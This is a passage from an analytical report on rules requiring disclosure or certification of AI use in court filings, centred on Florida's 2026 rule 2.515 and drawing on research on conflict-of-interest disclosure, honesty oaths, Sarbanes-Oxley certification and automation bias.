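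### What conflict-of-interest research suggests

Researchers have studied the disclosure of conflicts of interest for much longer than the disclosure of AI use. Doctors and financial advisers often have to disclose conflicts such as a commission on the product they recommend, in the hope that clients will treat the advice with caution. Glessmer notes that Schilke and Reimann compare the two kinds of disclosure.

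Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, so they depended on advisers who could examine it closely. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, but other advisers earned more when it was too high. Some estimators whose advisers had this conflict read a notice explaining how the adviser was paid.

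Disclosing the conflict of interest made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict suggested an average of about $20 per jar when the conflict was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators who read the notice gave the advice less weight, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and they made larger errors. The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the expected skepticism, or felt entitled to do so because the estimators had been warned.

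Later experiments complicated this result. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest could lower clients' trust in the advice but make them more likely to follow it, because they worried that refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased if a third party made the disclosure or if clients could decide in private. A lawyer's opponent doesn't feel this pressure, but a junior employee reviewing the boss's AI-assisted report might hesitate to ask for the sources.

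Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) gave advisers that choice, and more of them avoided the conflict when they expected to have to disclose it, so that they could report having none. Sah (2019) also found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first, because it reminded them of that norm. Having to disclose AI use might likewise remind a lawyer of the duty to check its output.

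Readers, however, may not react to disclosure at all. In a randomised trial covering roughly 1,500 manuscripts at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) gave some peer reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures and withheld them from others. The disclosures made no significant difference to the reviewers' ratings of quality. Because the reviewers were doing their usual work, this result is more relevant to journals than experiments in which people guess about coins.

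A judge who reads "generative AI helped prepare this brief" doesn't know how many citations to doubt, just as an estimator who learns that an adviser has a conflict of interest doesn't know how many dollars to subtract. But the judge can look up the cases, whereas the estimators could not examine the jars. Disclosure is much more useful when readers can do more than guess how far to discount what they are told.

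The motives also differ. The coin advisers made money by misleading people, while an author gains only the time saved by not checking an invented citation. The equivalent of the advisers' exaggeration would be an author checking less because readers have been warned. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it with AI.

Cain and colleagues controlled the notices themselves, so every disclosure was true and no adviser could suppress one. This is the most important difference from AI disclosure, where an author who used AI can usually stay silent. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers avoided conflicts because they were reluctant to declare them. The same reluctance could lead authors to avoid AI or to hide that they used it.

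### The author's calculation

In the first experiment by Reif and colleagues, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone about the tool.

Suppose a researcher has used AI to draft part of a paper. If she declares it, she will lose one unit of esteem. If she says nothing and somebody exposes her, she will lose five, but she puts the chance of that at 2%. Her average loss from silence is therefore 0.1 units (2% of five), a tenth of the loss from declaring. In general, declaring leads to a smaller average loss only if the chance of exposure is greater than the loss from declaring divided by the loss from exposure, which is 20% here.

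The table shows how different policies might change her choice. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Cost of declaring | Cost if exposed | Chance of exposure | Average cost of hiding AI use | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disclosure rule | 1 | 5 | 2% | 0.1 | Hide it |
| Much better detection | 1 | 5 | 25% | 1.25 | Declare |
| Universal question | 1 | 20 | 2% | 0.4 | Hide it |
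| Promise that removes half the penalty | 0.5 | 5 | 2% | 0.1 | Hide it |
| Universal question, promise and slightly better detection | 0.5 | 20 | 5% | 1.0 | Declare |

Only a very large improvement in detection would change the author's choice here on its own, but three modest policies together would also change it. Real authors also care about honesty and following rules, so some will declare even when staying silent would benefit them more. Schilke and Reimann warn in their follow-up paper that if only these authors bear the penalty, the rule punishes the people it should encourage. They recommend strict enforcement wherever disclosure is compulsory.

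How undisclosed AI use is detected matters as much as how often. If software detects it by recognising AI prose, a researcher can avoid exposure only by declaring her AI use, writing the text herself or disguising the AI's prose better. If false citations reveal it, as in *Mata* and *Hussein*, she can also avoid exposure by checking her references. She would still be breaking the disclosure rule, but her paper would be accurate. An authority that cares mainly about errors should spend its money on checking citations, even if that produces fewer declarations.

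A universal question like BMJ Group's forces authors to lie if they want to hide AI use, which the table represents as a higher penalty for exposure. Asking everyone may also make declaring less damaging, because an author who answers yes no longer stands out for raising the subject. The Microsoft experiment resembled this arrangement, since every piece of code came with a statement of whether its author had used AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which readers distrusted AI-written text when they believed that some texts came from AI and others from people. Reliable answers from everyone would let readers tell the two apart. But if readers think many authors are lying, a "no" will not reassure them.

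A promise not to penalize disclosure helps only if it covers the people whose opinion the author fears. The Canadian court's promise, for example, does not bind opponents or clients. Even a sincere judge or editor may unknowingly think less of someone who declares AI use. Hiding the declaration from the people who judge the work would protect the author better, but they could not then use it to decide what to check. Authors can also protect themselves by being vague. One participant in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of how researchers write such statements, planned to "keep it high level". A vague declaration is less risky for the author but less useful to anyone who wants to know which passages need checking.

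Some of the disadvantage of disclosing also can't be removed without defeating the purpose of the rule. According to Times Higher Education, He and Bu suggest that authors stay silent partly because they fear "stricter scrutiny". An editor can promise not to think less of authors who declare AI use, but can't promise not to check their papers more closely if that is why the journal asks. A researcher who has opened none of her 50 references has much more to fear from extra scrutiny than one who has opened them all, so the authors whose work most needs checking have the strongest reason not to disclose.

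## Florida's replacement of disclosure with a certificate of accuracy

Several Florida state courts had begun requiring filers to disclose their use of generative AI, but in June 2026 the state Supreme Court ended those requirements and instead made everyone who signs a filing vouch for its legal citations. Because the courts no longer ask about AI use, filers have no reason to hide it.

### The circuit orders

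Florida's trial courts are divided into 20 circuits, and the chief judge of each can issue administrative orders for it. The order for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Miami-Dade County, took effect on 15 January 2026. Its standard statement, which county judge Benjamin quotes in *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, began "Generative artificial intelligence was used in the preparation of this filing". The signer then certified that "all factual assertions, legal authority, and citations" had been independently checked and accepted full responsibility for the contents.

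The same wording appears in *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), which Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit issued on 13 February for Brevard and Seminole Counties. Florida's Fifteenth Judicial Circuit (2026) issued an order with the same title for Palm Beach County in April, and also required filers to name the AI program. All three orders combined a disclosure rule with a certification of review.

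The courts differed on what counted as use. The Eighteenth Circuit covered any generative AI tool used in preparing a document but did not define the term. The Fifteenth Circuit's list of uses included legal research, translation and note taking. In Miami-Dade, according to Benjamin, filers had to disclose tools they used to draft or significantly revise a filing. Benjamin lists "Westlaw Precision AI" among the tools to disclose, while the Fifteenth Circuit exempted "Westlaw Precision". A lawyer with cases in both courts therefore had to know which features of her research software she had used.

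### The two texts side by side

On 28 May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida amended rule 2.515, which sets out what a signature on a court filing certifies. In a separate order, it told the state's other courts that they "may not impose" their own disclosure or certification requirements about AI. Both changes took effect on 15 June.

| | Fifteenth and Eighteenth Circuits' orders | Amended rule 2.515 |
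|---|---|---|
| Who makes the statement | Lawyers and self-represented litigants who used generative AI | Everyone who signs a filing |
| Form | Written out on the filing | Implied by the signature |
| AI use | Disclosed; in Palm Beach, with the name of the tool | Not mentioned |
| Legal citations | The signer certifies an independent check | The authorities "exist and are accurately cited" |
| Facts | The same independent check | "Good grounds", to the best of the signer's knowledge |
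| Quality of the argument | Only a general acceptance of responsibility | The same "good grounds" |
| Confidential information | Not in the certificate | Not mentioned |
| Possible penalties | Striking the filing, refusing the request, payments, contempt, referral to the Florida Bar | Reprimand, contempt, striking the filing, dismissal, costs, attorneys' fees, other sanctions |

Under the circuit orders, as at Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board, a lawyer who concealed AI use avoided the certificate as well as the notice. The amended rule closes that gap, which matters in cases like *Eclectic Synergy, LLC v. Mona Seredin and The Estate of Alexander Seredin* (2026), decided by Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal the day before the amendment. A lawyer had cited a Florida decision that does not exist, and blamed a clerical mistake in research he had left to a paralegal. He did not acknowledge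 using AI. The judges found his explanation "not credible", but a court enforcing a disclosure rule against him would still have had to establish that he used AI, whereas under the amended rule it would only have to look up the case.

The new representation is also stricter than Rule 11, at least as written. The words "knowledge, information, and belief" qualify the signer's promise of good grounds but not the promise about legal authorities. A lawyer who carefully looks up all 20 of her cases and misses one error has therefore made a false representation. A judge may choose not to punish her, and must give her notice and a hearing before imposing any punishment. But the rule does not give her the 21 days that Rule 11 allows for withdrawing a paper.

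Writing for Florida's Second District Court of Appeal in *Capital Standard, LLC v. U.S. Bank National Association*, Judge Rothstein-Youakim (2026) held that the amendment had "simply made more explicit" what a signature already certified. That is right about a lawyer who checks nothing, as in that case, because such a lawyer has no good grounds for the filing. But the older wording would probably have protected a careful lawyer who made one mistake, so the court's view is less clearly right for that lawyer.

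The scope of "accurately cited" is also unclear. The signer may be vouching only for the case's name, volume and page number, or also that the case supports the point. The difference matters because most of the errors in *Capital Standard* involved real cases that had nothing to do with the argument. For example, the lawyer cited a decision about whether a houseboat qualified for a homestead exemption to support a point about the rights of people who buy property in good faith.

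The Fourth District seems to favour the broad reading. In *Kid International LLC v. City National Bank of Florida* (2026), the court listed invented cases together with misquoted and misdescribed ones and cited the amended rule when it ordered the lawyer to explain them. But it also cited its older power to punish bad filings, so it did not have to decide what the rule's new words mean.

Florida's amended rule guards against factual errors less well than the circuit orders did. Suppose a lawyer has AI summarise a witness's testimony, and the summary contains an admission the witness never made. Under the circuit orders, a lawyer who had not compared the summary with the transcript would have signed a false certificate. The amended rule's new promise does not cover testimony, which is not a legal authority, so the court would have to ask whether the lawyer believed there were good grounds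 for the filing.

### The reasons for each approach

The Supreme Court called the circuit orders "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns" but objected that they had created "a patchwork of differing disclosure and certification obligations". That is a good reason to adopt a single rule, but a statewide disclosure rule would have been equally uniform. The court wrote only that its approach, an accuracy certificate, would "better balance" the needs of the courts and the people who use them, and did not argue that disclosure had failed.

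The Eighteenth Circuit had justified its order partly on the grounds that transparency about AI promotes accountability, fairness and public confidence. It also cited an appeals court's complaint that judges "should not have to parse case citations" to find out whether cases exist. An AI notice does little to address that complaint, because a judge who takes it as a warning will check the citations more carefully, and a judge who relies on the attached certificate is still trusting the filer.

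Benjamin makes a fuller case for disclosure. Lawyers already attest to their filings by signing them, and Benjamin does not claim that AI changes their duties. Instead, Benjamin argues that disclosure makes the use of AI visible and "confirms that the attorney has independently verified" the contents. But the certificate provides that confirmation, and a court can require one without also requiring disclosure. Benjamin also says that disclosure does not imply misconduct. Judges may well not intend it to, but the experiments on trust suggest that some opponents and clients will see it differently.

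Benjamin's rule of thumb was that filers should disclose a tool that creates new content but need not disclose one that only checks or reformats existing material. This rule can fail when a tool changes content it was only asked to tidy. *Attys Regret Unnoticed ChatGPT Errors In Conn. Court Filings* (Read, 2026) reports that Connecticut lawyers asked ChatGPT to reduce repetition, meet a word limit and format two briefs for the state's Supreme Court, and it altered their legal arguments without their noticing. Lawyers who think of such a task as formatting would see nothing to disclose. An accuracy certificate avoids the problem, since an altered citation is wrong whatever the lawyer meant the software to do.

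The strongest argument for the circuit orders is that they warned people of the danger. The Fifteenth and Eighteenth Circuits both explicitly prohibited "hallucinated legal authority" and told filers to check AI output independently. The amended rule mentions AI only in its commentary, so a litigant who trusts a chatbot can sign the certificate in good faith. Macintosh Zheng saw the same weakness in Ontario's certificate. The Supreme Court allowed other courts to educate people about AI and warn them of sanctions, but did not require them to.

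### What has happened since June

The court adopted the amendment without prior consultation and invited comments until 11 August. It does not appear to have changed the rule afterwards, since the Fourth District was still citing the May amendment on 7 October and mentioned no revision.

Florida courts have continued to punish false citations. In *Capital Standard*, decided on 21 August, the lawyer Kenneth Keefe had filed an amended brief with at least 31 false citations or quotations. His opponent, U.S. Bank, pointed out that two of the cases did not concern the points he had cited them for. Keefe then filed a reply with 15 more errors, including an invented case. The court found that AI had been his main or only research tool. It fined him $1,000 for misusing AI and $500 for ignoring an order for more than a month, made him pay the bank's legal fees for answering the brief, and referred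 him to the Florida Bar.

Rothstein-Youakim described $1,500 as "on the gentler end of the spectrum". An Oregon appeals court, for example, had fined a lawyer $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation or misstated point of law. At those rates, Keefe's 46 errors would have cost at least $23,000. The size of a penalty evidently depends much more on the judges than on whether a rule mentions AI.

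The lawyer in *Kid International* had apparently tried to check his brief. His client had supplied research, his firm had used generative AI, and he said his "verification process" had failed to catch the errors. If so, he might have signed a certification of review believing it was true. A certificate of accuracy would have been false, however, because the brief cited a nonexistent case seven times. His corrected version still contained errors.

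Neither case shows whether the amended rule has made lawyers more careful. Keefe signed his briefs before the amendment, and the *Kid International* appeal dates from 2025. Sanctions also take time. More than seven months passed between the first order to Keefe and the decision on his penalty. At that pace, a lawyer whom a court challenged in mid-June 2026 would not be penalized until early 2027.

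*Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Rabb, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database held 54 Florida cases in early June. There appears to be no later published figure for Florida, and a simple comparison would be misleading because the 54 include at least one case from a federal court, where neither the circuit orders nor rule 2.515 applies. Lawyers who appear before Judge Berger, a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida, still have to attach an AI certificate.

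Miami-Dade required disclosure for exactly five months, which gives researchers an unusually good opportunity. They could compare filings from before, during and after that period with filings from circuits that never had such an order, much as they could with the federal judges' orders. They could also count how many filers disclosed AI use, which nobody seems to have done.

### Connecticut and New York

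Connecticut adopted a verification rule in June 2026 as section 4-9 of its court rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Connecticut Family Law in 2026* (Shattuck, Nelson and Nemiroff, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Anyone who uses generative AI "in the creation or editing" of a document must independently verify the citations, legal authorities and evidence the AI produces. Because the rule covers editing, it suits lawyers who ask ChatGPT to shorten a brief better than Benjamin's rule of thumb does. It also covers invented evidence, which Florida's new certificate does not.

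Anyone who files a document automatically represents that they have reviewed the rule and made "good faith, diligent efforts" to comply, but they do not have to tell the court that they used AI. A careful lawyer who misses an error has not broken this promise, because it is about effort. Many self-represented litigants may make the representation without having reviewed the rule.

The penalties can include a nonsuit, which ends the plaintiff's case, or a default judgment against a defendant. Both fall on the client, who may not have known the lawyer was using AI. Florida's rule also allows dismissal, but the court in *Capital Standard* let Keefe's clients file new briefs and made him pay personally.

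Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* adds that neither the court nor its clerk has to review documents for compliance. The rule's definition names ChatGPT and several other products, including Google Bard and Neeva, whose names went out of use well before 2026. Lists of products date quickly, but the phrase "and similar technology" keeps the definition usable. Connecticut's Appellate and Supreme Courts have since published their own AI rules, according to Law360's *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers On Hook For AI Errors*.

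New York rejects mandatory disclosure as a matter of policy. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the court rules from 1 June. Under the order, courts should not require people to disclose AI use because their duties "already apply to all submissions, regardless of whether AI tools were used". Individual courts may adopt a model rule under which anyone who uses AI must review the document carefully and, by signing it, certifies that they have done so and that it contains nothing fabricated.

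A June notice from the New York State Unified Court System says the new rule requires lawyers who use AI to conduct this review. But in the order, the requirement appears only in the optional model rule. Where a judge has not adopted it, older rules against frivolous arguments and false statements still bind lawyers. New York also leaves its judges more freedom than Florida does, since Part 161 says courts "should not" require disclosure, while Florida's order prohibits them from doing so.

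Unlike Florida's rule, a bill before the New York legislature, A.8546, would require disclosure. Every document drafted with generative AI would need a separate affidavit disclosing the use and certifying that a human being has verified the content. Paykin (2026), in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, criticises the bill's definition, which covers almost any software that learns from data, including software that makes scanned pages searchable, Google Translate, and even a phone calendar that suggests meeting times.

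Part 161 also defines AI broadly, but the breadth does much less harm there. A lawyer who is unsure whether her grammar checker counts as AI can comply with the model rule by making sure her citations are real, which she has to do anyway. Under A.8546, she would have to decide whether using the checker required her to swear an affidavit.

The bill also sets no penalty for omitting the affidavit. Paykin points out that a lawyer who swears a knowingly false affidavit risks prosecution for perjury, while one who files none does not. A lawyer who used AI and checked nothing would therefore be safer filing no affidavit, although they would still face punishment under existing rules for citing invented cases.

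### Making the check visible

Certificates and affidavits are promises, and experiments can test whether making one leads people to check. Courts can also require something that is hard to produce without checking.

National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) proposes that lawyers link every legal citation in an electronic filing to a government website or a reputable legal database. A lawyer who searches for an invented case will find nothing to link to and will discover the error before filing. The idea has a precedent in New York's Commercial Division, where judges hearing business disputes have been able to require links to cases and statutes since 2020.

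The article's claim that a hallucinated case "cannot be hyperlinked" is too strong. In *Eclectic Synergy*, the invented case's volume and page number belonged to a real decision about other parties, and the court noted that the citation linked to that decision. Software that creates links from volume and page numbers could produce a working link to the wrong case. Somebody has to follow the link to notice the error, though comparing the two case names takes only seconds.

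A link is even less helpful when the case is real but the lawyer has misdescribed it. The article concedes this, but calls citations to non-existent law the most common defect. Recent Florida cases suggest otherwise. In *Clerk of the Ct. v. Rangel* (2025), the court received a complaint about one case that did not appear to exist, nine misrepresented holdings and ten false quotations. Almost all of Keefe's errors were also ones that a working link would not have exposed.

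A later *National Law Review* article suggested filing copies of the cited cases. This has a similar weakness, and the copies can also be fake. When the court in *Mata* ordered the lawyers to file copies, they filed excerpts from ChatGPT. Links to an independent database are safer in that respect.

Florida's Second District has used a much better version. In *Rangel* it ordered copies with the supporting passages highlighted, and it later gave Keefe four days to mark "the exact place" in each case that corresponded to his claim. Nobody can highlight a passage about good-faith buyers in a genuine copy of a decision about a houseboat. Even if software did the highlighting, the judge or opponent could still see whether the passage supported the argument. The court issued these orders only after it had found problems. Requiring highlighted copies routinely would take up a lot of lawyers' time,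 but a court could limit the duty to the few authorities on which an argument mainly depends.

The third possibility is for courts to check citations automatically. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report inserting errors into 1,300 excerpts, most of them from federal appeal briefs written before AI drafting became common. An AI agent running on GPT-5, a 2025 model, with access to legal databases and the web, caught every non-existent case, 97.1% of wrong case names, 84.0% of misrepresented cases and 82.6% of false quotations. It caught far fewer wrong page numbers (18.2% in this account, 52.8% in the researchers' paper) because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Newer models probably make fewer reasoning errors, but they cannot check page numbers they have no access to.

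| Method | Case that does not exist | Real case misdescribed | Cost to a self-represented litigant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to every authority | Usually exposed when the filer looks for it | Missed unless somebody reads the case | None under the proposed rule, which exempts them |
| Copy of every authority | Exposed if the copy comes from a reliable source | Missed unless somebody reads the case | Finding every case, perhaps in a paid database |
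| Copy with the supporting passage highlighted | Exposed, on the same condition | Usually exposed | The same, plus time to find the passages |
| Automatic check by the court | 100% caught in the test | 84% caught in the test | Little, except for answering false alarms |

The exemption in the hyperlink proposal would limit the rule to lawyers and so leave out most of the people whom courts have caught. Rothstein-Youakim counted 497 US cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database in early August 2026, about 40% of the roughly 1,240 US cases that Langham had counted by late July. Requiring links or copies from everyone would cover the rest, but would also burden people who have cited real cases and cannot afford the databases that contain them.

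Automatic checking puts the burden on the court instead, which is fairer to people without lawyers. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could flag problems at or before filing, so that clerks could spend more time helping litigants and less time searching for cases that don't exist. The system must also avoid flagging filings that contain no errors.

If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct citations, a brief with 20 correct citations has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 minus 0.95 to the twentieth power). Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 18% of such briefs would be flagged. A court that automatically rejected flagged documents would turn away many careful litigants, and those without access to a commercial database would find it hardest to prove the software wrong. It would be much better to show the filer the warning and let a clerk look up the case if the filer disagrees.

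Free access to court decisions would help with all of these methods. Liu and colleagues point to CanLII, a free database that covers every Canadian jurisdiction and most court decisions. Canadian courts can reasonably expect a person without a lawyer to use it to check whether a case exists. Florida's rule requires self-represented litigants to make the same promise as lawyers, but it does not give them the means to check that the promise is true.

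## Research on whether signing and certifying make people check

Rules that require a certificate, such as Florida's, assume that people take more care over work they have to vouch for. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, by having only some lawyers or doctors sign for an AI draft and comparing how many errors each group missed. The nearest evidence comes from research on honesty pledges, company accounts and how well people find errors in AI drafts.

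### The signature at the top of the form

In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported in *PNAS* that people cheat less if they sign an honesty statement at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023) describe the first experiment in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*. Shu's team gave 101 students five minutes to solve 20 puzzles and promised $1 for each one they reported solving. The students threw away their worksheets, unaware that the researchers could trace each sheet to its owner, and declared their earnings on a mock tax form. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% overstated their score, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top.

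A second laboratory experiment, with 60 people, had a similar result, as did a field experiment in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. Customers who signed at the top of the form reported driving 10.3% more than those who signed at the bottom, which looked like greater honesty because higher mileage can raise a premium.

Governments tried to apply the finding, but later experiments did not reproduce it. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new experiments with a total of 5,794 participants. The five original authors joined for the last and most important one, which repeated the puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, 12 times as many as before. It had an 80% chance of detecting even a very small effect (0.1 standard deviations), and the position of the signature made no significant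 difference.

In 2021 Data Colada, the blog that Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson run, published strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. In that dataset, as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 1,000, nobody had driven more than 50,000, and thousands of people had written down their mileage without rounding it. *PNAS* retracted the paper that year. In 2023 the bloggers published evidence that somebody had also moved rows of data between groups in the puzzle experiment.

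Kristal and colleagues stress that these failures concern where people sign and don't show that signatures are useless. In their first experiment, they found no difference between signing at the end and not signing, but they consider that too little evidence for a conclusion. *Digital signatures* (2020) reports two further experiments in which no type of digital signature affected honesty.

### What newer studies of oaths find

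Much better evidence now exists on promises, as distinct from signatures. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025), Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax. They could lie without penalty, but they knew the tax would go to the Red Cross.

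People who took an oath declared 86.2% of their income on average, compared with 82.3% for those who took none, according to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*. Only ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect. The most effective one named the specific act, with people promising to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". It reduced the share of people who cheated from 31.3% to 18.5%. An oath stating that misreporting was forbidden came second, while appeals to people's self-image as honest had no significant effect.

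The timing of the oath may matter a little. IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* reports that oaths worked better just before people declared their income than before the sorting task, but the difference was not statistically significant. This only weakly supports the idea that Judge Berger's certificate, at the end of every filing, is a better reminder than Judge Starr's, which lawyers file once at the start of a case. However, the experiment tested gaps of minutes rather than months between oath and act. Making people retype the oath instead of ticking a box strengthened two of the oaths, including the best one, and a court could easily require the same.

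Pledges can also backfire. *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2024) reports a field experiment on university exams in which signing an honesty declaration doubled cheating compared with the control group, while close monitoring eliminated it. Follow-up experiments suggest that the declaration weakened the social norm against cheating. Students may have concluded that a university that asks for such a promise must have many cheats.

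Compulsory pledges may be weakest in teams. *Are mandatory oaths effective in groups?* (Kingsuwankul, 2025) found that a mandatory oath reduced lying when each member's pay was independent of the others', but had only a marginal effect when their pay was linked. Voluntary oaths worked better in both cases. These findings may apply to court certificates, which are never voluntary, because lawyers in the same firm often share the proceeds of a case.

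All these experiments are about lying, but most people who file an invented case don't know it is invented. Participants in the tax game knew what they had earned. A lawyer who hasn't checked an AI draft doesn't know whether its 20 cases exist, and promising to be honest won't help her find out, though she does know that she hasn't looked them up.

The research on oaths bears more on certifications of review than on accuracy certificates, because a lawyer who has checked nothing can't sign a certification of review without lying. Some lawyers will open the cases to avoid that. A lawyer who trusts the tool can sign an accuracy certificate in good faith, so Florida's certificate, though easier to enforce, probably prompts less checking. Even a certification of review may have a smaller effect than the oath had in the tax game, where honesty cost people only a little money, because checking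 a brief properly can take a lawyer an afternoon.

### Chief executives and their accounts

Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company that files regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to certify those reports personally, with heavy penalties for false certification. Congress passed the act in July of that year after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies.

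Section 302, as printed in the U.S. Code (2010), sets out the longer of two certificates. That certificate has rough parallels in the rules on AI.

| What the executive certifies under section 302 | Nearest equivalent for a lawyer's brief |
|---|---|
| He or she has reviewed the report | A certification of review |
| To his or her knowledge, it contains no untrue or misleading statement of an important fact and presents the finances fairly | An accuracy certificate limited to what the signer knows |
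| He or she is responsible for internal controls, designed them so that important information reaches the signers, and has evaluated them within the past 90 days | A statement that the firm has a procedure for checking citations and has recently tested it |
| He or she has told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by managers | None in the court rules described so far |

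Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors in its accounts. A chief executive who certifies the accounts only to the best of their knowledge could benefit from not knowing about errors. By also certifying that the controls bring important information to them, signers give up much of the excuse that they didn't know.

Section 906 requires a shorter certificate, which carries the criminal penalties. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, an executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the executive does so wilfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the two executives must also repay the bonuses and share profits they received in the 12 months after the company first published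 or filed the faulty version.

The SEC has mostly charged executives over false certificates in addition to other offenses. CLM's *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020), a law firm's review of five years of enforcement, found that the commission was reluctant to pursue false section 302 certificates unless there was also fraud or a significant accounting irregularity. An executive who signs without reading therefore faces little risk of SEC action if the accounts happen to be right.

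Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no evidence that certification made earnings figures more credible to investors. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told Yeager (2007) in *FSU researcher*. Investors may have learned more from certificates for companies whose accounts are hard to read, such as banks. The study measured what investors believed, so it can't show whether certifying made executives read their accounts more carefully.

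Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2022), in *The Certification Effect of New Legislation*, studied accountability instead. They examined whether companies replaced their chief executive within a year of a restatement, which is a correction of important errors in accounts already filed. They compared companies subject to the whole Act with those temporarily exempt from section 404, under which outside experts review a company's internal controls. The exemption applied to companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands.

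After the Act, exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace their chief executive following a restatement, while companies subject to the whole Act became 26% less likely. Pozner and colleagues argue that complying with a strict law made a company look respectable, so it was under less pressure to dismiss anyone. Alternatively, boards with independently reviewed controls may have had better reason to think that an error was not the chief executive's fault. But the researchers found no such difference in the replacement of chief financial officers, who are more directly involved in preparing the accounts, which fits their view that companies dismissed chief executives largely for show.

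The result suggests that certification may not guarantee accountability, since a law firm with an elaborate checking procedure might likewise find it easier to excuse a partner who signed a bad brief. But it doesn't show the effect of the signature itself, because chief executives in both groups had to sign.

Almost all research on Sarbanes-Oxley has trouble isolating the effect of the signature. Every company that files reports had to start certifying them at about the same time, so there is no comparable group of American companies whose executives did not sign. Section 302 also linked the signature to internal controls from the beginning, and outside reviews followed soon afterwards. According to FindLaw, companies had to use a revised certificate from August 2003, and the larger ones had to report on their controls for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2004. If accounts became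 more reliable in those years, the cause could be the signature, the controls, the auditors or the fear that followed the scandals.

Congress evidently did not expect a signature to be enough, since it also required controls and outside review, but most rules on AI have adopted only the certificate.

### How many errors reviewers catch

A person who signs honestly, after reading the whole document, may still miss what is wrong with it. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area. In a simulation, the doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

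- a mistake in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports on 20 doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error. On average, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

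The doctors knew that AI had written the drafts, so they already had the information a disclosure rule would provide. They could also have truthfully certified that they had reviewed every message. California waives its AI notice for messages to patients that a licensed professional has reviewed, but these results suggest that such a review can't be relied on to make the messages accurate. However, the experiment was small, and no real patient was at risk. The published summaries also don't mention a group that answered the same messages without AI, so some doctors might have missed the signs of ketoacidosis anyway.

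Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. A commission error is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a doctor approves the wrong medicine name even though the patient's record is available. An omission error is failing to act because the machine did not suggest it. Doctors who sent the stomach-bug reply without telling the parents to seek urgent care also made an omission error. These errors are harder to catch by reading the draft because the important information is missing from it.

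Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly produced by a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI's suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
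|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

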